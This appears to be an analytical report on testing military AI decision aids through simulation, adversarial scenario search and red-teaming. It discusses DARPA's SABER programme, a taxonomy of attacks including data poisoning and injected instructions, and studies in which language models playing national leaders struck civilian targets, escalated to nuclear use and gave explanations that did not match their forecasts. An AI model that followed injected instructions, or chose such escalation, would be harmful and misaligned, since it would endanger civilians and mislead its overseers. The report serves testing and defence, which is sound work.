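| Decoys above 56%, delay above 14 s | 900 | 700 | 87.5% | 78% |
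| Decoys above 64%, delay above 16 s | 400 | 400 | 50% | 100% |

Analysts use *coverage* for the share of all failures that fall inside the box, and *density* for the share of raids inside the box that fail. Widening the box raises coverage but lets in more successes, which lowers density. The right balance depends on who will use the rule. An engineer looking for the fault can work with the smallest box, because every raid in it shows the problem. An operator's warning based on that box would miss half of the failures. A warning based on the largest box would catch them all, but half of its alarms would be false, and operators who see many false alarms may start to ignore the warning.

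A rule that adds the two rescaled inputs together would catch all 800 failures and no successes. Combining inputs this way amounts to rotating the space before drawing the box, and Parker and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people find the results useful. Users preferred the accuracy and simplicity of the rotated results, but mainly when the combined inputs were similar in concept. Sensor noise and communications delay could qualify as similar because both leave the aid with a wrong position for the missile, and an analyst could report them together as one position error. The sum of decoy share and delay fits the failures in the example perfectly, but an operator would struggle to say what it measures.

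Parker and colleagues also interviewed experts, who found scenarios from traditional qualitative methods easier to understand and most useful for scoping a problem. They thought computed scenarios contained more relevant information and were better for understanding and choosing between trade-offs. The study was about decision support in general, so it is indirect evidence of how military staff would read such boxes.

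A peeling algorithm will find a box even in pure noise, because some part of any sample has more failures than average by chance. Testers can check for this by drawing a few hundred new raids inside the box and seeing whether the failure rate stays as high. They should also drop each condition in turn. If removing "fewer than 12 interceptors left" hardly changes the failure rate, that condition probably does not belong in the rule.

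### Searching outward from a seed scenario

Planners often care most about a few situations that their organisation has already agreed to prepare for. The Australian Department of Defence, for example, tests proposed forces against an approved set of scenarios. In *Feasible Scenario Spaces*, Bowden, Pincombe and Williams (2015) propose starting from each approved scenario and varying each important uncertainty to make conditions steadily harder, until the force can no longer succeed at acceptable risk. These breaking points mark the edge of the region of conditions in which the force can cope, and analysts can compare forces by the size of that region.

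For the air-defence aid, the seed might be a raid with half decoys, a delay of eight seconds and arrivals spread over five minutes. The tester first sets a limit, such as a failure probability of 10%, and checks whether the aid exceeds it at the maximum delay of 20 seconds. If it does, the breaking point may lie anywhere between 8 and 20 seconds. The tester tries 14 seconds, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and keeps halving the interval in this way. Seven steps narrow it to less than a tenth of a second. At 200 runs per step, that takes 1,400 runs, although results for delays close to the breaking point will leave some doubt about which side of it they are on.

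Halving the interval relies on the aid's performance getting worse as the delay grows. An aid that fails only at delays between 9 and 11 seconds, perhaps while it switches to a backup rule, would pass at 20 seconds, and the search would stop there. Running a few trials at evenly spaced delays first reduces the risk of missing such a failure.

Moving along one input at a time also misses failures that occur only when several inputs change together, as one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis does. The original aid, which fails only when three conditions coincide, would still work at any delay if the share of decoys stayed at half and the raid lasted five minutes. It would also still work if only the share of decoys or only the timing changed. If all three conditions worsen together at a steady rate, the aid fails five sixths of the way to the extreme, when the delay reaches 18 seconds. There are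 16 directions in which one of the eight numbers rises or falls, 112 in which two change together, and 448 in which three do. Testers can use total Sobol indices to help choose among them.

Bowden and colleagues' own example shows how leaving out interactions can make a package of weapons look better than it is. They compare packages that support ground troops, using fictional ratings from 0 to 1, and give each package the best rating of any weapon in it on each measure. One package pairs mortars with a ship-based loitering munition, a weapon that circles before it strikes. The mortars score 0.9 for reaching far inland but 0 for surviving enemy artillery. The loitering munition scores 0.3 for reach and 1 for survival. The package therefore gets 0.9 and 1, as if it could do both at once, although neither weapon can operate far inland under artillery fire. Bowden and colleagues call the assessment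 very simplistic and offer it only as an illustration.

The example shows why the seed alone is a poor test. In a scenario set on the coast of northern Australia, all three packages meet the requirements and the package that draws on all the joint forces scores best, so a staff that tested only this scenario would have chosen it. In another scenario, at least 500 kilometres inland with civilians nearby, a package of two land-based systems scores clearly best, though it still falls short on distance. According to Bowden and colleagues, the land-based package also covers more of the scenario space than the other two.

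Bowden and colleagues consider the region's edge more informative than its size, because knowing why success turns to failure there can help analysts predict what happens elsewhere. A simulation can locate the edge precisely, but analysts must still infer the reason for the change. In a seminar wargame, experts talk through a situation and look for the reasons first, but they locate the edge only roughly.

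When the system under test is software, replays can provide much of the missing explanation. A tester can run the same raid, with the same random events, just inside and just outside the edge, and compare the aid's internal data step by step. If the two runs match until the outer one deletes every track older than 18 seconds, the engineer can examine the line of code that deletes them. For a neural network, the comparison may show only that its scores changed.

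Rules of engagement and mission types are categories with no order from easy to hard, so Bowden and colleagues treat them separately and draw a new map for each.

### The Atlatl experiment

*Adversarial Experimentation in Atlatl* (Smith, 2025), a master's thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, combines several of these methods. Smith, a US Navy lieutenant, starts from the concern that military decision aids have to stay reliable in conditions harsher than those their developers tested. The thesis builds a test procedure on Atlatl, a wargame that Chris Darken wrote at the school.

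In Atlatl, as *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* (2025) describes it, red and blue forces take turns on a grid of hexagons with infantry, mechanised infantry, armour and artillery, and each unit can move once per turn. Combat is deterministic, but the paper estimates that one scenario still has about a billion distinct states, too many to explore exhaustively. Atlatl also suits large experiments. According to *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (Black, 2024), two AI players can fight each other without graphics or human input, and a fixed random seed gives different agents identical starting conditions.

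Smith tested three agents on a small scenario. Two, NAMaiV5 and NAMaiV9, follow scripts, and the third, Pascal, is a neural network trained on that scenario. Latin hypercube sampling then produced 20,000 varied scenarios.

The score for each scenario was the difference between the results of two matches, one of Blue against Red and one of Red against Red. The point of the additional match is presumably to provide a baseline, since it shows how the Red agent does when it plays Blue's side as well:

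score differential = result of Blue against Red − result of Red against Red

A baseline is useful because some scenarios are hopeless for any agent. If Blue has two units against six and loses by 300 points, the agent may have played well. If the Red agent loses by 320 points from the same position, the differential is +20, which shows no sign of a weakness. If the agent wins an easy scenario by 100 points where the Red agent wins by 250, the differential is −150, and a tester should look closer. But the differential can hide mistakes that both agents make, because they cancel out.

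Smith calculated Sobol indices from the differentials to identify the influential inputs, then ran a neighbourhood search for scenarios that lowered each agent's performance further. The search starts from one scenario, tries small changes such as different terrain in one hexagon, moves to a more damaging variant and repeats. The scenarios it found cut performance by up to 65%.

Smith compared the neighbourhood search with differential evolution, an evolutionary search that makes each new candidate by adding part of the difference between two members of its population to a third. The neighbourhood search was more efficient and reduced the score differential further. This may be because differential evolution relies on subtracting one value from another, which makes sense for the game's communications delays but not for terrain types such as open ground and city. The result could be different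 for the air-defence aid, whose eight inputs are all numbers.

The 65% figure is the largest reduction, so it is not typical. A large reduction is also not necessarily a failure, if failure means crossing a threshold set in advance. For example, an agent whose lead over the baseline falls from 200 points to 70 has lost 65% of its lead but is still ahead.

The agents had different weaknesses:

| Agents | Conditions that hurt them most |
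|---|---|
| NAMaiV5 and NAMaiV9 (scripts) | Unequal forces; a change of opponent |
| Pascal (neural network) | Scenario length; clusters of terrain absent from its training |

These results make sense, because people write scripts with particular opponents and a particular balance of forces in mind, while a network trained on one scenario has little reason to learn how to play on other maps. But the experiment cannot show that scripts and neural networks generally differ in this way. It included only one network, trained on a single scenario, and a network trained on thousands of maps might not have the same trouble with new terrain. Agents that learn can also struggle against new opponents. In *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning*, a red player that had learned by trial and error did worse against some of 16 scripted opponents than its learned values had predicted.

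Smith also drew heat maps of where terrain changes affected behaviour, and found consistent spatial biases, particularly near the centre of the map. An engineer could use these heat maps to decide which positions to replay. The biases do not by themselves prove that the agents are faulty, because units from both sides may often have to cross the centre, in which case terrain there would matter to any competent player.

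Atlatl and the three agents are much simpler than a fielded decision-support system and its setting. An air-defence aid works with noisy radar tracks, late messages and weapons that sometimes miss, while combat in Atlatl has no random element. The agents also make their own moves, so the experiment has no operator who might reject bad advice or accept it without checking. The weaknesses of NAMaiV5, NAMaiV9 and Pascal are therefore no guide to those of a system such as Maven. The procedure could carry over, but each step would take more work. Two matches in each of 20,000 scenarios come to 40,000 matches for one agent, and in a simulator with random events each match would have to be repeated.

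Knowing the conditions under which an AI fails is also useful to an enemy. UCSB's *Learning Vulnerabilities using Deception, Targeted Search, and Innovative Experimentation* describes a project in which the University of California, Santa Barbara, the Naval Postgraduate School and two other universities use Atlatl to expose weaknesses in AI decision-making, partly through sensitivity analysis. The project's stated aims include predicting, manipulating and disrupting the actions of an adversary's AI. An armed force that works out when its own decision aid fails has also worked out how an enemy could attack it, and would have good reason to keep the result secret until it has fixed the fault.

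## Testing an AI component inside a simulated operation

An enemy trying to exploit a decision aid would usually attack one part of it, such as a sensor or a classifier. Developers measure how often each part makes errors, but they cannot predict the effect on an operation from that rate alone, because later parts of the system correct some errors and magnify others. Testers have to run the part inside the whole system in a simulated raid to find out which errors are corrected and which are magnified.

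### One bad reading in the air-defence aid

Suppose a cruise missile is 30 kilometres from the defended site and closing at 250 metres per second, so it will arrive in 120 seconds. The radar reports every two seconds, and one report places the missile 1,200 metres too far away because of interference.

The fusion software compares each reading with the position it predicted from earlier ones. A simple tracking filter then moves its distance estimate part of the way towards the new reading and corrects its speed estimate. In this example, it moves the distance estimate by half the gap between the prediction and the reading, or 600 metres. It changes the speed estimate by a sixth of the gap divided by the two seconds between readings, or 100 metres per second.

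The filter has halved the distance error, but the missile now seems to be closing at only 150 metres per second. A simplified version of the aid ranks tracks by expected arrival time, so four decoys due in 130, 150, 170 and 190 seconds now rank above the missile.

| Stage | Without the bad reading | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Radar reading | 30.0 km | 31.2 km |
| Distance after fusion | 30.0 km | 30.6 km |
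| Closing speed after fusion | 250 m/s | 150 m/s |
| Estimated time to arrival | 120 s | 204 s |
| Place in the ranking | 1st | 5th |
| On a display of the top three | Yes | No |

A 4% error in the reading has become a 70% error in the arrival time. Whether this does any harm depends on the rest of the raid. If no other track were due within 204 seconds, the missile would still rank first despite the error. A test of the radar alone could not show whether the error matters, because it would not include the decoys.

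A larger error can do less damage. Many tracking programs discard a reading that is too far from the prediction. With a limit of 2,000 metres, the filter would discard a reading with a 5,000-metre error and keep the missile's track on the predicted path, but it would accept the reading with the 1,200-metre error. A test that scored the radar on its average error would penalise the discarded reading more than the accepted one.

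Later readings also help correct the ranking. After one correct report the missile is back in second place, and after another it is first. An operator who looks at the screen five seconds after the bad reading may never know that anything went wrong. But some displays might hold the order steady for ten seconds to stop the list from flickering. The operator would then see three decoys and no missile for the whole ten seconds. If the operator fires at the decoys in that time, a two-second fault will have wasted three interceptors.

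Testers can trace such errors by running the same raid twice, with the same random events, and corrupting the reading in only one run. Over many raids, they can estimate what share of errors passes through each stage. If 40% of bad readings change the ranking, 25% of those push the missile out of the top three, and operators act on half of the resulting lists, then 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 5% of bad readings lead to a wrong engagement. In raids with many decoys, the first two figures might be 90% and 80%, which would raise the result to 36% even though the radar is the same.

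An error rate measured in ordinary operation is also a poor guide to errors caused by deliberate interference. If 1% of readings are bad and the errors are independent, two in a row will occur about once in 10,000 pairs. An enemy may be able to cause ten in a row, and the filter would treat them as evidence that the missile really is slower.

### Kinds of interference

Tests of AI in military settings cover four main kinds of interference. Deceptive inputs, such as decoys, camouflage or patterns that cause a classifier to make errors, change what the sensors detect. Data poisoning corrupts a model's training data. Jamming blocks or degrades sensors and radio links. Injected instructions are text in a report or message that a language model follows as if it came from the user.

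Each kind of interference needs its own experimental set-up. Deception and jamming can begin at a chosen moment, so testers can run the same aid with and without them. Poisoning alters the aid before the raid starts, so testers have to train one version on clean data and another on altered data, then run both through the same raids. Injected instructions, like the altered information in OpenART Arena, may have no visible effect until much later, so a test has to continue well after the interference.

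There is little public evidence of how well any of this works in the field. Researchers have known since at least 2014 that someone who controls an AI system's input can manipulate its output, but according to DARPA's *SABER* page, nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. An enemy would rarely have either advantage. Testing against a simulated attacker with complete knowledge therefore gives a pessimistic result, which is useful as long as testers also simulate attackers who know less.

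### Whole systems and DARPA's SABER programme

Majumdar and colleagues make the general case for testing systems as well as models. They argue that each point where an AI component joins existing software is a possible weakness, because errors or attackers can alter the information passing between the two. They also want testers to study how people use the product, including whether users come to rely on it too much. Their proposal covers a system's life from the first idea, through data collection and deployment, to retirement, when users may carry outdated assumptions over to its successor.

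Majumdar and colleagues still want model tests, and the air-defence example shows why. When the whole aid fails, the cause could be the radar, the filter, the ranking or the display, and testing each part separately is the easiest way to narrow it down. They propose that findings should pass in both directions, so that testers re-examine the system when they find a weakness in a model, and use experience with the system to decide which model tests to run first. Their paper is an argument without experiments, mostly about generative AI, and they concede that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer fully to AI.

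SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is an attempt to test military AI in this wider way. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* quotes SABER's programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, as saying that "there are more areas of vulnerability than just the model", including the surroundings, the sensors, the data and the links between them. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) sets out the programme's hypothesis that a red team combining physical deception, attacks on AI models, cyber attacks and electronic warfare can assess battlefield AI more effectively than a team without these techniques.

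DARPA plans two series of exercises with real vehicles. In the first, an uncrewed ground vehicle has to cross terrain to reach a goal, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. In the second, the red team tries to make a drone fail in reconnaissance or strike missions. The attacks directly affect perception, the software that locates the vehicle and classifies its surroundings. They affect route planning and driving only indirectly, much as the bad radar reading affected the ranking.

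Each series lasts nine months and has four experiments. Bastian measures the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

where P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack on a normalised scale, and the θs are weights that add up to one. (For the drone, the slides list the mission failure rate as the performance under attack, but the formula makes sense only with the success rate.) The later experiments should raise R by 10%, 20% and then 40% above the level in the first.

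Suppose the weights are a half, a quarter and a quarter, T and C are both 0.4, and attacks slow the vehicle from 10 to 6 kilometres per hour. Then R is 2. If better attacks slow the vehicle to 4 kilometres per hour, R rises to 2.5. R also rises to 2.5 if the vehicle still travels at 6 kilometres per hour but the attacks take half the time and money. A 25% gain could therefore mean a more vulnerable vehicle or only a more efficient red team, so a commander would need to see P separately. A rise in R also would not confirm the hypothesis by itself, because the same team could improve through practice over four experiments. Only a comparison with a team that lacked the new techniques would separate their effect from that of practice.

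SABER covers only part of a decision-support system. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes language models, and therefore injected instructions, as well as cyber attacks on command-and-control nodes. The programme does consider effects on the decisions of a human "on-the-loop", who supervises the system and can step in. The red team will work with four levels of access to the system, from full knowledge of its internals to almost none, which should help show how much the laboratory results depend on the attacker's inside knowledge.

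DARPA does not appear to have published results from either series. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems, and the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. If the programme's 24 months began in February, the first ground-vehicle experiment would have taken place around the middle of 2026, and the drone experiments would follow in 2027. Detailed results may not become public even then, because participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance and DARPA has to approve any publication.

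### Language models in simulated crises

Planning tools that contain language models raise a different problem, because their recommendations have no single right answer. Researchers have studied what such models tend to choose by placing them in simulated crises, where the model plays a national leader and its choice takes effect immediately. These simulations therefore give evidence about which options a model would favour as an adviser, but not about what a commander would do with its advice.

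The approach took shape in 2024. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) summarises two studies from that year. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Developers have since replaced those models, but researchers still use the experimental designs.

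*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* adapts Rivera and colleagues' code to study how models choose targets. Six fictional nations, all played by the same model, face a 14-turn air conflict. Each turn, every nation picks three actions from a list of 30, including five strikes on civilian targets such as hospitals and five on "dual-use" targets such as railway stations. The study ran three models 30 times each, with ten runs set in each of three regions.

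| Model | Civilian targets struck per run | Runs with at least one such strike | Dual-use targets struck per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | 20 of 30 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About 10 of 30 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | 5 of 30 | 14.77 |

Any deliberate strike on a civilian target would breach the laws of war if a human approved it, so none of these models could safely propose targets without a check. The rates are low compared with random choice, though. A program that picked its actions at random would hit about 42 civilian targets in a run of up to 252 actions. The design may also have encouraged violence, since half of the available actions were strikes, and the study had no human players for comparison.

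Civilian strikes clustered within runs, a pattern the averages don't show. Gemini-2.5 made 27 such strikes across 30 runs. If these had been scattered at random, about 18 runs would have contained at least one, but only five did. Runs with any civilian strikes had about five each, and the same is roughly true for the other two models. The models seem to differ much more in how often a run includes any civilian strikes than in how many follow the first. One strike may well provoke the next, because every nation receives a summary of the previous turn.

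A tester who ran Gemini-2.5 once would have had a five-in-six chance of seeing no civilian strike, and would have needed 17 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Even 30 runs leave a wide margin of error, because five runs with a civilian strike out of 30 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 34%. The study found no clear effect of region on civilian strikes, but with ten runs per region it could have detected only a large one.

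The length of each run matters as well as the number of runs. The study assigned each type of civilian or dual-use target a fixed number of expected deaths, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city, based on a few historical cases. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Because the number for each type was fixed, the rise means the models shifted towards more harmful types of target as the conflict went on. A test limited to a single recommendation at the start of the crisis would not have shown this shift.

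Payne tested three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) in a simulated nuclear crisis between two superpowers. The models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw verbal descriptions of these actions but not the scores Payne used to rank them.

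GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in scenarios with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight of the sides it played with a deadline, compared with one of six without (a game against its own copy counts as two sides). If deadlines made no difference, a split that extreme would arise by chance about three times in a thousand, assuming the sides are independent, which is a generous assumption. Its record against other models also improved, from no wins in four games without a deadline to six in eight with one, but this is weaker evidence because there were so few games.

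Each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so, as Payne acknowledges, something else in those scenarios could have contributed. Each pair of models also played its six games across different crises, with little repetition of any one. Running the same crisis 30 times with a deadline and 30 times without would show the deadline's effect much more clearly. Testers still have good reason to include time limits when they define the scenario space, because a model that looks cautious without them may not be cautious when time is short.

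The results also show why testers should record the recommendation separately from the outcome. Payne's simulator occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, to represent accidents and unauthorised acts. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of such a replacement. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini 3 Flash reached all-out war once, by choosing it. A measure based only on how the games ended would have counted all three wars as the models' own choices.

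The most worrying result for planning staffs may be that no model made a concession in any game, although eight of the available actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. Payne suggests that training may make concession hard for models to learn, or that the models treat every concession as ruinous to their reputation. The games also ended with a winner, which may have made concessions look like defeat. A staff that relied on such a model for courses of action might never see a compromise among the options, and would find that omission harder to catch than a bad option.

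A model's explanation is not a reliable warning either. In one deadline game, Gemini 3 Flash wrote that its opponent's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but then forecast only another threat. GPT-5.2 accurately described its own forecasting problems but kept forecasting the same way. An officer who read only the explanations might conclude that the forecast accounted for the danger.

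### The operator's part in the test

The human who formally decides can matter more than a difference between two versions of an aid. Suppose the first version gives a wrong recommendation in 10% of raids and operators catch 60% of the errors, which leaves 4% of raids with an uncorrected error. Developers then reduce the error rate to 6%. The operators come to trust the new version and catch only 20% of its errors, so 4.8% of raids now go wrong. The component has improved and the operation has got worse. (The example ignores correct recommendations that operators reject, which a real test should also count.)

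Over-reliance means that an operator accepts a wrong recommendation they would have caught without the aid. The public evidence about over-reliance on Maven is mostly anecdotal. Manson's story of the artillery targeter makes over-reliance plausible, but it does not show how many of the targets he accepted were wrong.

The US Air Force brings real operators into its experiments with AI command tools. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a two-week event near Las Vegas in which a Space Force member led a crew of Air Force battle managers, with software developers working beside them. Researchers collected data on the crew's workload, and the experiment's leader said that a well-designed team of humans and machines can free up an operator's attention. A larger experiment followed in May 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS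 Experiment* (Host, 2026) reports that its director claimed "a significant acceleration in decision-making speed", although the data were still being analyzed. Neither a lighter workload nor faster decisions would be evidence against over-reliance, because operators who stopped checking the AI's recommendations would also have less work and decide faster.

To measure over-reliance, testers need raids in which they know the aid is wrong, and a comparison group that plays the same raids without it. Suppose 12 operators each play 40 raids with the aid, which gives a wrong ranking in four of them, for a total of 48 wrong recommendations. If these operators fail to engage the dangerous missile in 24 of those cases, and 12 others fail in only 12 of the same 48 cases without the aid, the aid has doubled the misses in those raids. The difference is 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of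 about 19 points, or more if operators vary a lot in skill. Without the comparison group, the testers would have blamed the aid for all 24 misses, even though some operators also missed the missile without it.

Testers need to choose the share of wrong recommendations carefully. A search program can supply as many failures as they want, but operators who see the aid fail in every second raid will soon stop trusting it, and testers will learn little about how they would use an aid that is usually right. At a more realistic rate of one failure in 100 raids, the 12 operators would see only about five failures in total across the 480 raids with the aid. Testers also can't replay a raid with the same operator, who will remember it. At five minutes each, the 480 raids take 40 hours of operators' time, so it makes sense to let a program search thousands of simulated raids first and give operators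 a small selection.

Replacing the operators with a program would remove these limits, but the results would then depend on assumptions about how operators behave. If the aid is wrong in 14% of raids, the failure rate is 12.6% when the simulated operator accepts 90% of its errors and 7% when the operator accepts half of them. The simulation cannot be used to determine which acceptance rate is right, because the programmer chose that rate as an input.

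A language model playing the operator would at least react to the situation, but there is little reason to expect it to react as an officer would. Lamparth and colleagues found clear differences between models and human experts, though the models they tested are now old. The newer models Payne tested never made a concession. If the aid also contains a language model, the two may share blind spots, and the simulated operator would then approve errors that a person might have caught.

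A simulated operator that accepts every recommendation is still worth including, although it isn't realistic. In the example, it gives a failure rate of 14%, which is the rate the force would face if the human check caught nothing. Real operators could do worse only by rejecting good advice more often than they catch bad advice, and an experiment with people can check whether they do.

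## What simulated testing can and cannot show

After searching thousands of simulated raids and trying a few with real operators, testers can show that the air-defence aid can fail in a particular way. For example, one credible scenario is enough to show that it can rank a cruise missile sixth when most of the raid is decoys and messages arrive 18 seconds late. But no number of scenarios alone can establish that the aid is reliable, because that claim also covers raids nobody has run. CSET similarly says that red teaming a language model can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, so it treats the results as a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions.

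To claim reliability, testers need an argument that leads from their record of runs to future operations. It has a statistical part and five premises:

- the simulator is faithful where it matters
- the scenarios match those the aid will meet
- the measure captures what commanders need
- the tested version is the fielded one
- the aid behaves in tests as it does in use

If a reviewer gave each of the five premises a 90% chance of being true, and the premises were independent, the chance that all five are true would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and running more simulations would not raise it.

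### What a clean record proves

Suppose the aid passes n independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 20,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.00015, or one failure in 6,700 raids. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound.

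| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time at one second per run | Time with an operator, at five minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 20 seconds | Under 2 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 5 minutes | 25 hours |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 5.6 hours | 1,700 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 35 days | 250,000 hours |

A modest computer cluster can easily complete three million simulated runs, but that many runs with people or real equipment would be infeasible. Engineers who test physical products can usually do very few. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) cites an argument that 14 runs may be enough to demonstrate 90% reliability with 90% confidence. The basic formula gives 22, so the lower figure must depend on further assumptions about how the product fails.

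A single failure makes the target harder to reach. One failure in 20,000 runs raises the bound to about 0.00024, and bringing it back to 0.00015 would take about 31,700 runs in total, with no second failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports the same pattern for road tests of self-driving vehicles, using a more elaborate model.

The runs also have to be independent. If the testers drew only 200 raids and ran each one 100 times, and a given raid nearly always ends the same way, the 20,000 runs provide little more evidence than 200 would. The bound is then closer to 1.5% than to 0.015%. Testers often do not know how strongly their runs depend on one another. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) handles this by allowing for the worst case, a dependence that would probably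 produce a clean record even from a system that misses its target. A longer clean record still counts in the system's favour under that assumption.

Developers can invalidate the calculation without meaning to. If the aid fails in 12 of its first 20,000 raids and they adjust it until the same 20,000 raids produce no failures, the clean result shows only that they dealt with the faults they had seen. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* accounts for developers having already tuned a system to pass. A valid bound requires raids that were not used in the tuning.

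A correct bound on the failure rate applies only to the distribution the testers sampled. Suppose a version of the aid fails only when five conditions coincide, each in the worst tenth of its range: many tracks, a high share of decoys, nearly simultaneous arrival, heavy sensor noise and a long communications delay. Testers who sample evenly across these ranges will produce that combination once in 100,000 raids on average. A test of 20,000 runs has an 82% chance of missing it, and the resulting upper bound of 0.00015 on the failure rate would still be correct for the raids they sampled.

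An enemy who has worked out the weakness can choose the tracks, decoys and timing, so that only the noise and the delay are left to chance. The aid then fails in one raid in 100, which is 1,000 times its average rate. If the enemy can also jam the radar and the radio links, the aid may fail almost every time. A failure rate is therefore a good summary of how the aid copes with weather and faulty equipment. For an opponent, it is more useful to report the worst result a search could find by changing only what the opponent controls, and how many runs the search took.

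### Whether the simulator is right where it matters

Nobody can stage a real missile raid to check a combat simulator. Some of the best evidence on how well simulated failures predict real ones comes from self-driving cars, because engineers can repeat a simulated test on a closed track.

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the pause lasted. They counted a case as unsafe if the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of the car's centre, which happened in 2% of 1,294 simulated cases. They then ran seven cases on a test track, using a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

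| Result in simulation | Cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, some only narrowly | 5 | 15 | 1 |

A split this uneven would come up less than once in 100 times if the simulator could not tell dangerous cases from safe ones, assuming independent runs. The simulator did separate the two, but it was much less accurate on detail. In one case the closest approach was 5.85 metres in simulation and 1.94 metres in one of the track runs. With only 15 runs, the true rate of unsafe behaviour in the cases that looked safe could be as high as 32%.

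When the team also fed the conditions recorded on the track back into the simulator, the simulated car still departed from the real one's path by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at the worst point. Fremont and colleagues list several possible causes, including GPS errors in the starting position, incomplete physics, sparser laser-scanner data and software running on different hardware. They conclude that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

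Simulation alone can predict a real system's failures poorly. In two examples in *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024), a predictor built only on simulation identified failures with 11% and 36% accuracy. Adding a limited number of trials on the real system raised the accuracy to 89% and 100%.

These researchers had a real system to compare with, but a force preparing for its next war has none. This gap matters less because the simulator has to be accurate only where the test result depends on it. For the air-defence aid, this means position errors, message delays and the way decoys appear on radar. A force can record all of these in exercises with aircraft and target drones, rebuild the exercises in the simulator and compare the tracks. Testers can vary the simulator's assumptions to find which ones most affect the result. If a different model of radar clutter moves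 the failure rate from 14% to 2%, the clutter model needs checking before anyone quotes either figure.

Comparing simulated results with real experiments can also improve the simulator. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) describes tests of a robot that hands objects to people. In the early simulation, the robot's grip failed 20% of the time, compared with 3% in experiments, and the simulation did not include other faults that the experiments revealed. In later results, missed pressure readings occurred in 6.5% of 491 simulated handovers and 7.1% of 98 real ones. If the researchers had adjusted the simulator to fit those 98 handovers, they would need new real handovers to confirm the match.

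This answer does not extend to the enemy's decisions, so any result that depends on them stays conditional on the assumed tactics.

### False alarms and live trials

Some failures found in simulation are false alarms, either because the aid would not fail in the same situation outside the simulator or because that situation could never occur. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) raises the second problem about scenarios that search programs generate. False alarms can outnumber real failures even when the simulator is good. Suppose the aid would fail in 100 of 100,000 real raids, and the simulator reports all 100 failures but also wrongly reports a failure in 1% of the other raids. Of the resulting 1,099 alarms, 91% are false.

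Testers can easily remove many of these by repeating the run. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) reports that 53 of 412 alarms (12.9%) disappeared when the researchers repeated the simulation and took the median result. That filter would be dangerous for a decision aid that fails only some of the time. If an aid ranks the missile too low in 14% of runs of the same raid, its median result is still a "pass", so the filter would discard a real weakness. It is better to replay the run with exactly the same random events. If the outcome still changes, and the aid contains nothing random, the fault lies in the simulator or its connection to the aid.

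Rerunning tests in a second simulator removes more of the failures that the first simulator itself caused. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, used three driving simulators to test software that keeps a car in its lane. On one road with three curves, the car stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two. The researchers counted a failure as valid only if it occurred in all three. By that standard, 47% of the failures found by searching in one simulator were valid, compared with 70% when the search scored each road in several simulators at once. Agreement between simulators is still weaker evidence than a trial, because the simulators may share a simplification. A failure that appears in only one may also be real, if only that simulator models the effect that causes it.

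The remaining alarms must be checked in a trial with real equipment. To check a simulated failure of the air-defence aid, a force could fly target drones along the missile's route, release decoys, and add an 18-second delay to the network. The aid would rank the tracks, but nobody would fire. A cheaper trial would use the real radar and network but inject artificial tracks. The survey of driving tests puts such mixed trials between simulation and live testing in both realism and cost.

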